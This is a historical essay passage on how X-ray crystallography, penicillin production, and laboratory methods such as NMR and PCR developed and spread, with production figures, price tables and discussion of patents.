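F₀ is the number of electrons in the unit, and h numbers the reflections. The amplitude |F_h| is the height of each wave, and the phase φ_h sets where its crests fall. A photographic plate records only intensity, which is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the phases are lost. A wave with h = 1 concentrates electrons at the start of the unit if its phase is 0° and in the middle if its phase is 180°, but the spot on the plate is equally dark in both cases.

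DNA's structure was easier to solve than those of proteins. Kendrew (1962), in *Myoglobin and the structure of proteins*, remarked that the question of its structure was "posed later and answered sooner". In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick built a model that explained Rosalind Franklin's diffraction patterns and fitted Erwin Chargaff's rules about the proportions of DNA's four bases. They did not need to recover the phases, because they could calculate the pattern that a complete model should produce. This worked because DNA is a regular helix. Proteins also contain stretches of helix, but their chains fold in ways that no one had predicted, as *Happy 100th, structural biology* points out.

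*The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas* (Berkes and Gaetani, 2026) uses crystallography and the double helix as its first example of a discovery that proved useful outside its original field. Much of this transfer happened because people moved. John Desmond Bernal, who led the early work on proteins at Cambridge, had trained with the elder Bragg. John Randall, a physicist who had worked on wartime radar, then took up biology and brought Franklin and Maurice Wilkins to King's College London (Jogalekar, 2010, *Microwaves, magnetism and machine grease*).

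### Wet crystals, mercury and computers

Proteins are hard to crystallise, but protein crystals were known before X-rays were. *Protein crystallization* traces the first to 1840, when Friedrich Ludwig Hünefeld described crystals of haemoglobin from earthworm blood. In the early 1930s Bernal received good crystals of the digestive enzyme pepsin, up to 2 millimetres long, from a laboratory in Uppsala, but X-raying them in the usual way produced only "a vague blackening". *Golden oldies* quotes the phrase from the 1934 paper. Bernal and Dorothy Crowfoot (later Hodgkin) realised that the crystals were drying out. They drew the crystals into thin glass tubes with the liquid in which they had grown, and got the first clear diffraction pattern from a protein crystal.

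Max Perutz joined Bernal's laboratory in 1936 and began to study haemoglobin. The method that eventually recovered its phases came from chemistry, where J. M. Robertson had published a version for a small organic molecule that same year. The idea is to add a heavy atom without disturbing the rest of the crystal, and to measure the reflections again. The differences show where the heavy atom sits, and from its position one can calculate the amplitude and phase of its own contribution. If P stands for the protein, H for the heavy atom and PH for the two together, then for each reflection

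$$|F_{PH}|^2 = |F_P|^2 + |F_H|^2 + 2|F_P||F_H|\cos(\varphi_P - \varphi_H)$$

The only unknown is φ_P, the phase of the protein. Suppose the protein's amplitude is 100, the heavy atom's is 30 with a phase of 0°, and the combined amplitude is 110. The cosine of φ_P must then be 0.2, so φ_P is either 78° or −78°. A second heavy atom in a different position gives another pair of candidates, and the true phase is the one that appears in both pairs. Real measurements contain errors, so additional heavy-atom crystals help. John Kendrew's group at Cambridge used five versions of the crystal for myoglobin, a smaller relative of haemoglobin that stores oxygen in muscle.

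Researchers were slow to try this on proteins partly because they doubted that one heavy atom would make a visible difference among thousands of light ones, according to Nobel Prize's *Perspectives*. But in 1954 Perutz and colleagues showed that mercury changed haemoglobin's reflections enough to reveal phases. Two years later Crick and Beatrice Magdoff published a way to estimate the effect. By their estimate, a single mercury atom in a protein of 1,000 atoms changes the intensities by about 25 per cent on average, according to *Introduction to phasing*.

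The remaining obstacle was the amount of arithmetic. Directly calculating a map with 10,000 reflections at 100,000 points requires a billion terms, which would take a person more than 30 years of nonstop work at one term a second. Crystallographers had shortcuts, including printed strips of precalculated waves from 1934, and Hodgkin used a punched-card machine in finding the structure of penicillin in 1945. Crystallographers first ran their calculations on electronic computers in 1952 and 1953, for inorganic crystals. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* dates the first use on a protein to the myoglobin work published in 1958.

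Kendrew's group had a rough model of myoglobin, at 6 Å resolution, in 1957 and an almost complete structure in 1960. The myoglobin work required about 250,000 measurements on 110 crystals, according to Pietzsch in *Speed read*. Perutz obtained the structure of haemoglobin in 1959, 23 years after arriving in Cambridge. *Wandering about allostery* records that *Nature* published the new myoglobin and haemoglobin results together on 13 February 1960.

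It is hard to say whether the phase problem or the lack of computing power delayed protein structures longer, because both were overcome within about two years of each other. If Perutz had tried mercury in 1937, the phases would have been of limited use without a computer to do the calculations, and a computer in 1937 would have had no phases to work with. A forecaster who judged by the removal of any one of these obstacles would have expected protein structures too soon.

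### The Protein Data Bank

Crystallographers founded the Protein Data Bank in 1971 as a shared archive of structures. PDBj, its Japanese branch, describes it as the first open-access digital resource in biology. The archive grew slowly at first. The table combines yearly counts from *PDB Statistics*, published by the archive's American branch, RCSB PDB, with a snapshot from RCSB PDB (2026). The latest figure also includes peptides and viruses, so it may not be exactly comparable with the earlier ones.

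| Date | Protein structures in the archive |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 13 |
| 1980 | 56 |
| 1990 | 437 |
| 2000 | 11,560 |
| 2004 | 24,802 |
| 1 April 2026 | 216,235 |

The number doubled about every two years in the 1990s, and has doubled about every seven years since 2004. These are counts of deposits, so part of the early rise could reflect a greater willingness to share results. But the work itself had also become much easier. Hendrickson lists what crystallographers still lacked in 1976, nearly two decades after the first protein model. They had no effective way to refine a rough structure, and could not yet use genetically altered cells to produce the proteins they wanted, so they depended on what they could purify from nature. (Kendrew's myoglobin came from sperm whales.)

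They also had no experimental stations at synchrotrons, ring-shaped accelerators in which circling electrons give off intense X-rays. Researchers had known since at least 1971 that these machines could serve as X-ray sources. The beams contain a continuous range of wavelengths, so an experimenter can pick one at which a particular kind of atom in the crystal scatters abnormally and use the effect to work out phases. Nine stations at one synchrotron, the ALS in California, have together contributed more than 10,000 structures.

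Structures deposited in the archive make some later ones easier to solve. Related proteins often have similar shapes, so a known structure can provide starting phases for a new one. Michael Rossmann and David Blow laid the basis for this technique, molecular replacement, in 1962. It requires a known structure from a suitable relative, but it is now the main way of finding phases, according to *A history of experimental phasing in macromolecular crystallography*. The archive also supplied the training data for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

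On 1 April 2026 the Protein Data Bank held 251,806 structures, 81 per cent of them from X-ray crystallography. X-rays account for a smaller share of new structures. Researchers deposited a record 20,975 in 2025, and RCSB PDB attributes 53.1 per cent of these to X-rays and 45.3 per cent to electron microscopy, which can image many large molecules without crystals.

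## Penicillin from laboratory mould to mass production, 1928 to 1950

By the time Dorothy Hodgkin worked out penicillin's structure from X-ray patterns in 1945, American factories were making more than six tonnes of the drug a year. They could make it without knowing its structure because a mould produced the molecule. But the mould produced very little, and much of that broke down before anyone could extract it from the broth. Americans could first buy penicillin at a pharmacy sixteen and a half years after Fleming's observation, and about three quarters of that time had passed before the first patient received the purified drug.

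### The first ten years

On 3 September 1928 Fleming came back from holiday and found a mould growing on a dish of staphylococci, the bacteria that cause boils. The bacteria had disappeared in a clear ring around the mould. He asked two assistants, Stuart Craddock and Frederick Ridley, to isolate the active substance, but it was so unstable that they produced only crude solutions. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* notes that Fleming's paper of June 1929 mentioned medical uses only in passing. Harold Raistrick, a biochemist in London, also tried to purify penicillin and failed.

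Fleming's use of the crude juice on culture plates kept some bacteriologists interested in penicillin. It may also have helped to keep the mould in circulation, and a replacement would have been hard to find. *The Discovery of Penicillin* (Gaynes, 2017) reports that Charles Thom, the US Department of Agriculture's expert on moulds, had 1,000 strains of *Penicillium* in his collection, and only one besides Fleming's made penicillin.

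Penicillin's instability only partly explains the delay. In Sheffield in 1930 the doctor Cecil Paine cured several eye infections with crude filtrate from the mould, but he never published his results. Fleming did not inject his own filtrate into infected animals to see whether they recovered, the test that later persuaded the Oxford group to continue. Few doctors at the time expected any chemical to cure a bacterial infection inside the body, and they had little reason to until the sulphonamide drugs did so in the mid-1930s. The lack of a reason to try contributed to the delay, as it had with X-ray diffraction before 1912.

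### Oxford, 1939 to 1941

The pathologist Howard Florey and the biochemist Ernst Chain began serious work on penicillin at Oxford in 1939. Their colleague Norman Heatley found a way to extract it, which relies on the fact that penicillin is a weak acid:

1. Filter out the mould, then chill the broth and acidify it. In acid, penicillin loses its electric charge and dissolves more easily in an organic solvent than in water.
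2. Mix the broth with amyl acetate, a solvent. The penicillin moves into it and leaves many of the impurities behind.
3. Mix the solvent with slightly alkaline water. The penicillin regains its charge and moves back into the water.

Acid also destroys penicillin, so the first two steps have to be done quickly and at low temperature. Raistrick had got penicillin into a solvent but lost it when he evaporated the solvent. Heatley avoided that step by moving the penicillin back into water. Another biochemist, Edward Abraham, then removed more impurities by running the solution through a column of alumina, a technique that was new at the time.

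In May 1940 Florey infected eight mice with deadly streptococci and gave penicillin to four of them. By morning the four untreated mice were dead and the other four were alive. If penicillin had made no difference, the chance that all four deaths would be among the untreated mice would have been 1 in 70.

Testing the drug in people required far more of it. The Oxford group processed up to 500 litres of broth a week, growing the mould in baths, bedpans, milk churns and food tins, and paid a team of "penicillin girls" £2 a week to tend it. On 12 February 1941 Albert Alexander, a 43-year-old policeman with abscesses on his face and in his lungs, became the first patient. He improved within days. *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy* (Conniff, 2020) describes how the researchers, short of penicillin, recovered it from his urine and injected it again. The supply still ran out,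 and Alexander died. Later patients did better, but a university laboratory could not make enough penicillin for an army.

### Raising the yield

Britain's chemical industry was fully occupied with the war, so Florey and Heatley went to the United States in the summer of 1941. The Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin* dates their arrival at the Department of Agriculture's laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, to 14 July, and work began the next day. The laboratory had a division that specialised in fermentation, the use of microbes to make chemicals.

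The laboratory first changed what it fed the mould. Andrew Moyer replaced the sucrose in Oxford's broth with lactose, then added corn steep liquor, a by-product of maize processing that the laboratory tried in nearly all its fermentations because it wanted to find a use for it. The American Chemical Society credits the liquor with a tenfold rise in yield. Shao (2024) puts the rise at thirtyfold in *From Small Wonder to Big Salvation*, an essay for a student history competition. The laboratory later added phenylacetic acid, which the mould builds into the penicillin molecule, and the yield rose further.

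The next problem was the mould itself. Fleming's strain grew as a thin film on the surface of the broth, so doubling output meant doubling the number of flasks or trays. Growing the mould throughout a deep tank would avoid this, but Fleming's strain made only traces of penicillin when submerged. Kenneth Raper's group at Peoria screened other strains and found one that grew and produced tolerably well in these conditions. Soil samples then arrived from around the world, but the best strain came from a mouldy cantaloupe in a Peoria fruit market. Gaynes puts its output at six times that of Fleming's strain. Researchers at the Carnegie Institution used X-rays to produce a better mutant of it, and a group at the University of Wisconsin improved that mutant with ultraviolet light.

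Even with a suitable mould, a deep tank was hard to run. The mould needs air, but bubbling air through corn steep liquor caused severe foaming until the drug company Squibb found a chemical that stopped it. The air also had to be sterile, because bacteria that got into the broth could destroy all the penicillin in three hours, according to *Science*, a mid-1944 report in Time. Engineers had to design new cooling systems to hold the temperature steady and new mixers to stir the broth efficiently.

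Tanks cut the mould's minimum growing time from six days to three and saved a great deal of labour. Pfizer opened the first large commercial plant to grow the mould in tanks on 1 March 1944, in a former ice factory with 14 tanks of 9,000 gallons each. Together they could hold about 477,000 litres, more than 900 times what the Oxford group had processed in a week.

Extraction remained wasteful for longer. A tonne of broth contained only 20 to 60 grams of penicillin, and up to two thirds of that could break down during purification. Manufacturers worked at low temperatures and eventually freeze-dried the product. The American Chemical Society describes a change from one-litre flasks with yields below 1 per cent to 10,000-gallon tanks with yields of 80 to 90 per cent. These percentages presumably refer to the share of penicillin that survived processing, since the broth was always very dilute.

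Robert Coghill, who led the fermentation work at Peoria, said in 1944 that his laboratory's methods had sped up production 150-fold. Corn steep liquor gave a tenfold gain, the cantaloupe strain a sixfold gain and the shorter growing time a twofold gain, which multiply to 120 and so roughly account for his figure. This calculation is crude because nobody measured the gains independently, but it suggests that no single breakthrough was responsible.

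### Output and price

Manufacturers measured penicillin in units of antibacterial strength because early batches varied widely in purity. A milligram of the pure sodium salt contains 1,667 units. The American Chemical Society gives US output as 21 billion units in 1943, 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945. HistoryNet gives the same figure for 1943, but 1,633 billion for 1944 and 7,052 billion for 1945.

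The two figures for 1944 differ by a single digit, so one is probably a copying error. *War Production in 1944* (1945), the official report of the War Production Board, which directed American war industry, put output in 1944 at almost 80 times that of 1943. This slightly favours the higher figure, 1,663 billion, which is about 79 times the 1943 output of 21 billion units, while the lower figure is about 78 times. The two figures for 1945 do not really conflict, since 7,052 billion is also "more than 6.8 trillion". Both are well above the plan in the report, which was for about 400 billion units a month and is its only figure for 1945.

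A second official count, by weight, seems to conflict with these figures. In 1956 Henry Welch, who ran antibiotic testing at the US Food and Drug Administration, put output at 29 pounds in 1943, 3,200 in 1944 and 14,000 in 1945, which implies a 110-fold increase from 1943 to 1944. But Welch reports in *Certification of Antibiotics* that early penicillin had only 100 to 200 units per milligram. At that strength 29 pounds would have held at most 2.6 billion units, while 29 pounds of pure penicillin would have held 22 billion, almost exactly the usual figure for 1943. The 3,200 pounds for 1944 match the usual figure only at about 1,150 units per milligram, close to the strength of the ordinary product in 1945. Welch's series therefore seems to give the weight of pure penicillin for 1943 and of the impure product after that, so the count in units is a better guide to growth.

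| Year | US output, billions of units | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | |
| 1944 | 1,663 | 79 times |
| 1945 | 6,800 to 7,052 | 4.1 to 4.2 times |
| 1949 | 133,229 | 19 to 20 times in four years, or about 2.1 times a year |

American penicillin production grew fastest between May 1943 and May 1944, a surge that yearly totals obscure. Plants made 100 billion units in May 1944, 250 times as much as a year earlier, so output had doubled about every six and a half weeks. Welch recalls that buyers used everything the factories made, and in mid-1944 Time reported that production was still far behind demand because researchers were finding new uses for the drug faster than new ways to make it. The rapid growth therefore shows how quickly factories expanded, and has little to do with how quickly doctors decided to use penicillin.

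According to the Agricultural Research Service, the price of penicillin fell from $20 a dose in July 1943 to $0.55 three years later, so it halved about every seven months. A dose was probably 100,000 units, because Welch gives $20 as the most the Army paid for that amount. The 1946 figure in the table assumes the same dose size.

| Date | Price of 100,000 units |
|---|---|
| 1943 | up to $20 |
| Mid-1944 | about $3.50 |
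| Mid-1946 | $0.55 |
| 1949 | less than $0.10 |
| Late 1955 | less than $0.02 |

One dose was rarely enough. Treating a severe case of blood poisoning took about a million units. That amount would have cost $200 at the highest price of 1943, and it cost $35 in mid-1944. Prices per pound are less informative because a pound of penicillin in late 1943 could be mostly impurities. In December 1943 Scientific American's *Penicillin Poses Production Problems* put the cost at about $18,000 a pound, while HistoryNet gives $45,000.

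### What the war contributed

Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, wrote in 1945 that penicillin had gone from the laboratory to large-scale use "in a fraction of the time it would have taken without such leadership" (quoted in Shao). Bush had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government did several things that drug companies would have struggled to do alone.

The government's Committee on Medical Research brought the firms together in October 1941. Merck, Squibb and Lilly had done some work on penicillin before Florey arrived, but by Shao's account neither they nor the other firms at the meeting made any promises. They had reason to hesitate, because a cheap chemical synthesis would have made fermentation plants worthless. At the next conference in December, ten days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Coghill reported on the yields from corn steep liquor. George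 Merck said that if his company's laboratories could confirm the results, industry would make the kilogram of penicillin that Florey wanted. The firms got the news about yields and the news of war almost together, so it is impossible to say which changed their minds.

From 1943 the War Production Board picked 21 firms out of more than 175 and gave them top priority for building materials. This mattered because penicillin researchers were competing for equipment with the atomic bomb project's laboratories, according to MIT Technology Review. The Board also controlled where all the penicillin went. The armed forces were waiting for every batch, so manufacturers had little need to worry about finding customers, at least while the war lasted.

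Know-how moved between firms more easily than usual, though less freely than some accounts suggest. *Alexander Fleming*, a biographical article, describes an "unprecedented free exchange of technical information". But according to the American Chemical Society, companies did their own research and kept the committee informed, and the committee could share their results if they agreed. Some firms also made private agreements to collaborate. The government required companies to license their penicillin patents to it, according to *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO*. Heatley's test for penicillin strength also spread. A sample is placed in a small cylinder on a plate of bacteria, and the width of the clear ring that forms shows how much penicillin the sample contains. Heatley took the test to Merck, and it became the industry standard. Without a common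 test, laboratories could hardly have compared their yields.

None of this would have produced much penicillin without existing skill in mould fermentation. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* says manufacturers were already growing moulds in large vats to make citric acid for soft drinks and tinned food. Pfizer had started in 1919, after the First World War disrupted exports of Italian citrus fruit. Shao dates the start of the Department of Agriculture's research on mould fermentation to 1916 and its patent on a submerged method to 1935.

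The Committee on Medical Research also paid for a large effort to synthesise penicillin chemically, which it thought at the beginning of the war was the more likely route to mass production, according to *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025). The effort failed, although it had the same committee behind it, the same urgency and the same waiting customers as the government's other penicillin programme. The chemists were trying to build a molecule whose structure was still unknown in late 1943. The structure became clear in 1945, and it contains a strained ring of four atoms that breaks very easily. Chemists did not achieve a practical laboratory synthesis until 1957.

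So coordination and guaranteed demand were not sufficient. They worked for fermentation, where people with 20 years of experience knew how to attack the remaining problems. Britain's experience suggests the same, since it had the discovery, the extraction method and at least as urgent a need, but lacked spare factories and workers. The comparison is imperfect because Britain also faced air raids and shortages of materials, and there is no country that had the fermentation skill but not the war to compare with. Most plausibly, existing skill made mass production possible by the mid-1940s and the war brought it forward, though nobody can say by how many years.

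Penicillin was also the best result of a programme whose results were mixed. The same committee's search for new malaria drugs tested more than 14,000 compounds, but its main wartime success was showing how to use an existing one. All the committee's medical research contracts together cost roughly $21 million in the dollars of the day, about as much as the $20 million that *Time* magazine reported for penicillin plants alone. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) notes that policymakers often cite the wartime effort as a template for other problems, as some now do for AI.

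### Soldiers first, then civilians, then other countries

In September 1943 American factories could make enough penicillin for only a few hundred cases a week, according to BusinessWeek's *Push for Penicillin* (1943). The armed forces had priority, and by 1944 the Army was receiving 85 per cent of American output. Chester Keefer, a Boston doctor, rationed what was left for civilians. He released it only where other treatments had failed, and required the doctor in charge to report fully on the patient, which gave his office evidence on which infections responded. By 1944 penicillin was the main treatment for syphilis in the American and British forces.

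Limited distribution to civilians began through selected hospitals on 1 May 1944, and ordinary pharmacy sales began on 15 March 1945, just over four years after the first patient was treated. That was fast for a new class of drug, but the figure excludes the 12 years before that first treatment, and the speed depended on a customer who took most of the early supply at almost any price.

Penicillin's effect on soldiers' survival is harder to isolate. Gross and Sampat report that for every American soldier who died of injuries, slightly more than one died of disease in the First World War, compared with 0.07 in the Second. Penicillin explains only part of this decline, since sulphonamides, vaccines and better malaria control also reduced deaths from disease, and the First World War had coincided with the 1918 influenza pandemic.

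Other countries waited longer for penicillin. In January 1944 the British government had about 2.1 billion units a month to distribute, and 96 per cent went to the armed forces, according to The National Archives. American plants made about 75 billion units that April. The service that treated casualties in Britain received 40 million units a month, and one official thought it might need 5 billion after the invasion of France. Most British firms switched to deep tanks only after the war. The British public could not get penicillin on prescription until 1 June 1946, more than 14 months after Americans could.

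German officials asked the Pasteur Institute in Paris for Fleming's strain and received one that made no penicillin, according to *What's in a Name?*, a history of antimicrobial drugs. But secrecy can't fully explain why Germany failed to mass-produce the drug, because Fleming had sent *Penicillium* cultures to a German doctor in the 1930s. The Dutch developed penicillin independently and had it on the market in 1946. After the war, participating firms divided the patent rights among themselves under an international agreement, so scientists who wanted to help other countries start production were unsure whether the firms would enforce their rights.

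### Resistance

Some bacteria were resistant to penicillin before it had cured anyone. In 1940 Abraham and Chain described a bacterial enzyme that destroys the drug. Fleming knew that many species were not susceptible, and in early trials at his hospital he insisted on testing each patient's bacteria before treatment. In his Nobel lecture of December 1945 he warned that taking too little penicillin would kill the susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply.

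At Hammersmith Hospital in London, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that penicillin-resistant strains caused about 14 per cent of staphylococcal infections in 1946 and about 59 per cent in 1948. Staphylococci pass easily between patients on a ward, so one hospital's figures are weak evidence about the rest of Britain. But they show that penicillin could become much less useful against a common infection within two or three years of becoming plentiful. Unlike X-ray machines, antibiotics become less effective for everyone when they are heavily used.

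### Penicillin as a research tool

Biologists found uses for penicillin beyond Fleming's culture plates. In 1948 Bernard Davis, and independently Joshua Lederberg and Norton Zinder, used it to find rare mutants. Their method relied on the fact that penicillin prevents bacteria from completing their cell walls, which kills growing cells but is nearly harmless to those that are not growing.

Geneticists wanted bacteria that had lost the ability to make a particular nutrient, such as an amino acid, because each such mutant could help them identify a gene for one step in the cell's chemistry. Looking for them one colony at a time was very slow. With penicillin, a researcher could instead do the following:

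1. Put a large population of bacteria in a broth that lacks the nutrient.
2. Add penicillin. Normal cells make the nutrient for themselves, start to grow and die. The mutants cannot grow, so they survive.
3. Remove the penicillin and supply the nutrient, so that the survivors can multiply.

If one cell in 100,000 is a mutant, and penicillin kills 999 of every 1,000 normal cells but no mutants, about one survivor in 100 is a mutant. This makes mutants about a thousand times easier to find.

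Animal cells have no wall of this kind and tolerate doses that kill bacteria. This made penicillin valuable in cell culture, where a bacterium that divides every half hour can overrun animal cells that divide about once a day. John Enders and his colleagues in Boston used penicillin and streptomycin, another antibiotic, when they grew poliovirus in cultures of human tissue in 1949. Penicillin does not protect cultures from mycoplasmas, because these bacteria have no cell walls, and they often go unnoticed. From the 1970s, genetic engineers also made use of resistance to penicillin. They attached a resistance gene to the DNA they wanted to put into bacteria, then used ampicillin, a relative of penicillin, to kill the cells that had not taken up the DNA.

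Penicillin also encouraged the search for other antibiotics but did not start it. René Dubos found tyrothricin in 1939 by looking for soil bacteria that attack other bacteria, and Selman Waksman's laboratory at Rutgers University found streptomycin in 1943 through a similar search. Penicillin gave drug companies the fermentation plants, the methods and a commercial reason to join the search. Welch listed 24 clinically useful antibiotics in 1956, some still in trials, and 20 of them dated from 1947 or later. By then, researchers had described 3,000 to 4,000 antibiotics, so fewer than one in 100 had proved useful to doctors.

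Research papers followed a different course from production. Gross and Sampat count essentially no papers on penicillins before the war, 450 a year at the wartime peak and about 150 a year afterwards. Papers on antibacterial drugs more generally settled at about twice that number.

Streptomycin's history suggests how much of penicillin's long delay came from being first. Streptomycin reached the market in 1946, three years after its discovery, and manufacturers made 3,800 pounds of it that year, which Welch attributes to their experience with penicillin. Penicillin's output fifteen years after its discovery was 29 pounds.

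## How laboratory methods spread after 1945

In 1950, a biologist who wanted penicillin for a cell culture could buy it. A technique is harder to pass on because part of it is skill, which people cannot always fully write down. The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the term "tacit knowledge" for this unwritten part.

The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how one design of gas laser spread between laboratories. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran the laser in early 1968, but official secrecy delayed the announcement until 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Physicists who had never built one needed personal contact with someone who had. Some failed even with that help, and they could not tell whether they had learned enough until they tried.

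A lack of tacit knowledge can delay the replication of a measurement. Around 1980, Russian researchers measured the quality factor of sapphire, which is roughly how long a crystal keeps ringing after someone strikes it. Western laboratories did not repeat the result until 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of the delay to Western groups' lack of the necessary skill, although they had not been trying for all of that time.

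Published instructions are often incomplete. Hunt's *Inventing the Methods Section* cites a 2021 Center for Open Science review of 193 cancer experiments. The reviewers could not design a repeat of any of them without asking the original researchers for details. Publishers have started series that describe methods at greater length, including *Methods in Enzymology* in 1955 and *Nature Protocols* in 2006, but a longer description still leaves out whatever its author does without thinking.

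Many techniques spread first through personal contact. In 1973 the British biologist Edwin Southern invented a way to find a particular sequence among fragments of DNA. He sketched the procedure on scraps of paper for other scientists, who could pass it on if they credited him. He published it two years later (Fore, Wiechers and Cook-Deegan, 2006, *The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property*). Personal contact works well among acquaintances, but one person can teach only so many laboratories. A method usually reaches thousands of laboratories only after someone reduces the skill it requires.

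### Nuclear magnetic resonance

Instrument makers did this for nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which chemists use to work out the structure of molecules. Some atomic nuclei, including those of hydrogen, behave like tiny magnets. In a magnetic field of strength B they absorb radio waves at the frequency

$$\nu = \frac{\gamma}{2\pi}B$$

where γ is a constant for each kind of nucleus. The electrons around a nucleus shield it slightly from the field, so hydrogen atoms in different parts of a molecule absorb at slightly different frequencies. Ethyl alcohol has three hydrogen atoms in one position, two in another and one in a third. Its spectrum accordingly has three groups of peaks, with areas in the ratio 3:2:1.

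The physicists Felix Bloch at Stanford and Edward Purcell at Harvard developed nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) in the 1940s. Several laboratories built their own spectrometers, but the commercial ones grew out of work by Bloch's group with Varian Associates, a company in nearby Palo Alto, according to *Instrumentation for a Better Tomorrow* (National Academies Press). Varian's staff knew physics and electrical engineering, while most of their customers were organic chemists. The historian Carsten Reinhardt describes how John D. Roberts, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, mediated between them. Roberts's research and teaching helped other chemists accept the instrument.

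James Shoolery and his colleagues at Varian taught chemists how to work out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum. In 1960 the company developed the A-60, which the American Chemical Society's *NMR and MRI applications in chemistry and medicine* calls the first commercially successful NMR instrument. The Science History Institute's *Varian A-60 Proton NMR Console* dates its introduction to a 1961 conference. The A-60 was compact, stable and fairly affordable, and it plotted spectra on calibrated paper, so chemists could use it without expertise in radio electronics.

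To design such a spectrometer, Varian had to learn what chemists wanted from it, and Varian itself partly shaped what they wanted. Jody Roberts, in *Instruments and Domains of Knowledge*, traces this exchange through the *Journal of Organic Chemistry* from 1956 to 1969 and describes it as a negotiation over what the spectrometer was. The electron microscope also developed through movement between universities and industry. Heinze, Heidler and colleagues, in *New Patterns of Scientific Growth*, note that its developer, Ernst Ruska, kept improving it at a technical university, at Siemens and at a research institute.

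Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) took about 15 years to go from the first experiments to an instrument that ordinary chemists could run, while the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) took less than five.

### How PCR copies DNA

Kary Mullis, a chemist at the Californian biotechnology company Cetus, thought of PCR on a night drive in April 1983. The method copies a chosen stretch of DNA by repeating three steps:

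1. Heat the sample to about 95°C, which separates the two strands of each DNA molecule.
2. Cool it so that primers can attach. These are short pieces of synthetic DNA that match the two ends of the chosen stretch, one on each strand.
3. Let a polymerase, an enzyme that builds DNA, extend each primer along its strand. Each molecule has now become two.

The copies serve as templates in the next cycle, so the number grows exponentially. Starting from N₀ molecules, the number after n cycles is

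$$N = N_0(1 + E)^n$$

where E is the fraction of molecules that the reaction copies in each cycle. If E is 1, the number doubles every time, and 30 cycles turn one molecule into about a billion.

| Cycles | Copies if every molecule doubles | Copies if 90 per cent do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 610 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 376,000 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 230 million |

A small loss of efficiency in each cycle therefore reduces the final product by more than three quarters, but 230 million copies are still plenty for most purposes.

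The first version was tedious because someone had to add fresh enzyme in every cycle. Mullis used a polymerase from the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which the heat of step 1 destroyed. The Cetus group then tried bacteria that live in hot places and chose *Thermus aquaticus*, from the hot springs of Yellowstone. Its enzyme, Taq polymerase, survives 95°C. It also let the primers attach at a higher temperature, where they are less likely to stick to the wrong sequence.

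With Taq, a researcher could put everything into the tube at the start. The only step left was changing the temperature about 90 times, which a machine could do. Cetus formed a joint venture with the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer to build these machines, called thermal cyclers, and sell the chemicals.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 1983 | Mullis has the idea |
| 16 December 1983 | He sees the first signs that it works |
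| 14 November 1984 | Two colleagues get reliable results |
| 28 March 1985 | Cetus files its first patent application |
| 20 December 1985 | *Science* publishes the first paper, on a test for the sickle-cell mutation |
| November 1987 | Thermal cyclers and a reagent kit go on sale |
| 1991 | More than 1,000 papers cite the original publications |

PCR went from an idea to general availability in four years and seven months. Some critics suspected that Cetus had kept the method secret for the first two years for commercial reasons. Fore and colleagues conclude that most of the delay came from the difficulty of getting PCR to work, though the company also wanted to file for patents before publishing. Cetus was in no hurry to exploit the method. Its managers worried that PCR would take money from drug development, and colleagues largely ignored a poster that Mullis presented in June 1984.

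Much of what PCR needed already existed. Mullis's laboratory had automated the production of short DNA pieces and was making almost more of them than its freezer could hold, so primers were easy to get. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had described a related process, "repair replication", nearly 15 years earlier. The chemical company DuPont later used their papers to challenge the PCR patents, but the US patent office found the descriptions too vague and noted that they did not mention exponential copying. Plentiful primers plausibly made the idea more attractive in 1983 than it would have been around 1970, though Mullis was surprised that nobody had tried it.

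Demand for PCR grew quickly once other biologists saw the method. After Mullis spoke at a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in May 1986, Cetus began receiving many enquiries. The joint venture's net sales rose from $4 million in 1987 to more than $26 million in 1989.

### Licences and lawsuits

Cetus charged universities and other non-profit laboratories $15,000 up front for a licence. It also considered claiming royalties on anything users discovered with PCR, which *Business Week* compared to a software company demanding a share of a novelist's earnings. Licensed Taq cost nearly twice as much as unlicensed enzyme.

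The Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche bought the rights to PCR for $300 million in December 1991. A month later, it dropped the up-front fee for non-profit laboratories and let researchers obtain a licence by buying an authorised thermal cycler and using licensed reagents, without separate negotiation.

Many researchers used unlicensed products anyway. In a lawsuit against the supplier Promega, Roche named more than 200 people whom it accused of infringement, including scientists at Harvard and Stanford, but it sued only suppliers. A court ordered one maker of thermal cyclers, MJ Research, and its two founders to pay $35.4 million. The company had claimed not to know what its customers did with the machines, but a survey found that 96 per cent of the customers used them for PCR. Competitors also looked for ways around the patents. Lewis reports in *Innovations Expand Lab Power, Uses Of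 PCR Technique* that about a decade after PCR was invented, Stratagene was selling polymerases from organisms that Roche's patents did not cover.

To test whether the patents had slowed PCR, Fore and colleagues compared it with two unpatented tools, pBR322 (a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) and Maxam-Gilbert sequencing (a chemical method for reading DNA). They counted the papers that cited each tool's original publications each year. All three counts rose quickly, peaked, declined and settled at a fairly constant level. When the counts were aligned by years since publication, PCR's correlation was 0.91 with pBR322 and 0.84 with Maxam-Gilbert, where 1 would mean the counts rose and fell in exact proportion.

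These correlations are weak evidence that the patents did little harm, because a correlation depends on the shapes of two curves, not their size. If patents had halved each year's citations to PCR, both correlations would be the same. Fore and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show how PCR would have spread without a patent. They add that people who used unlicensed products may have avoided citing the PCR papers.

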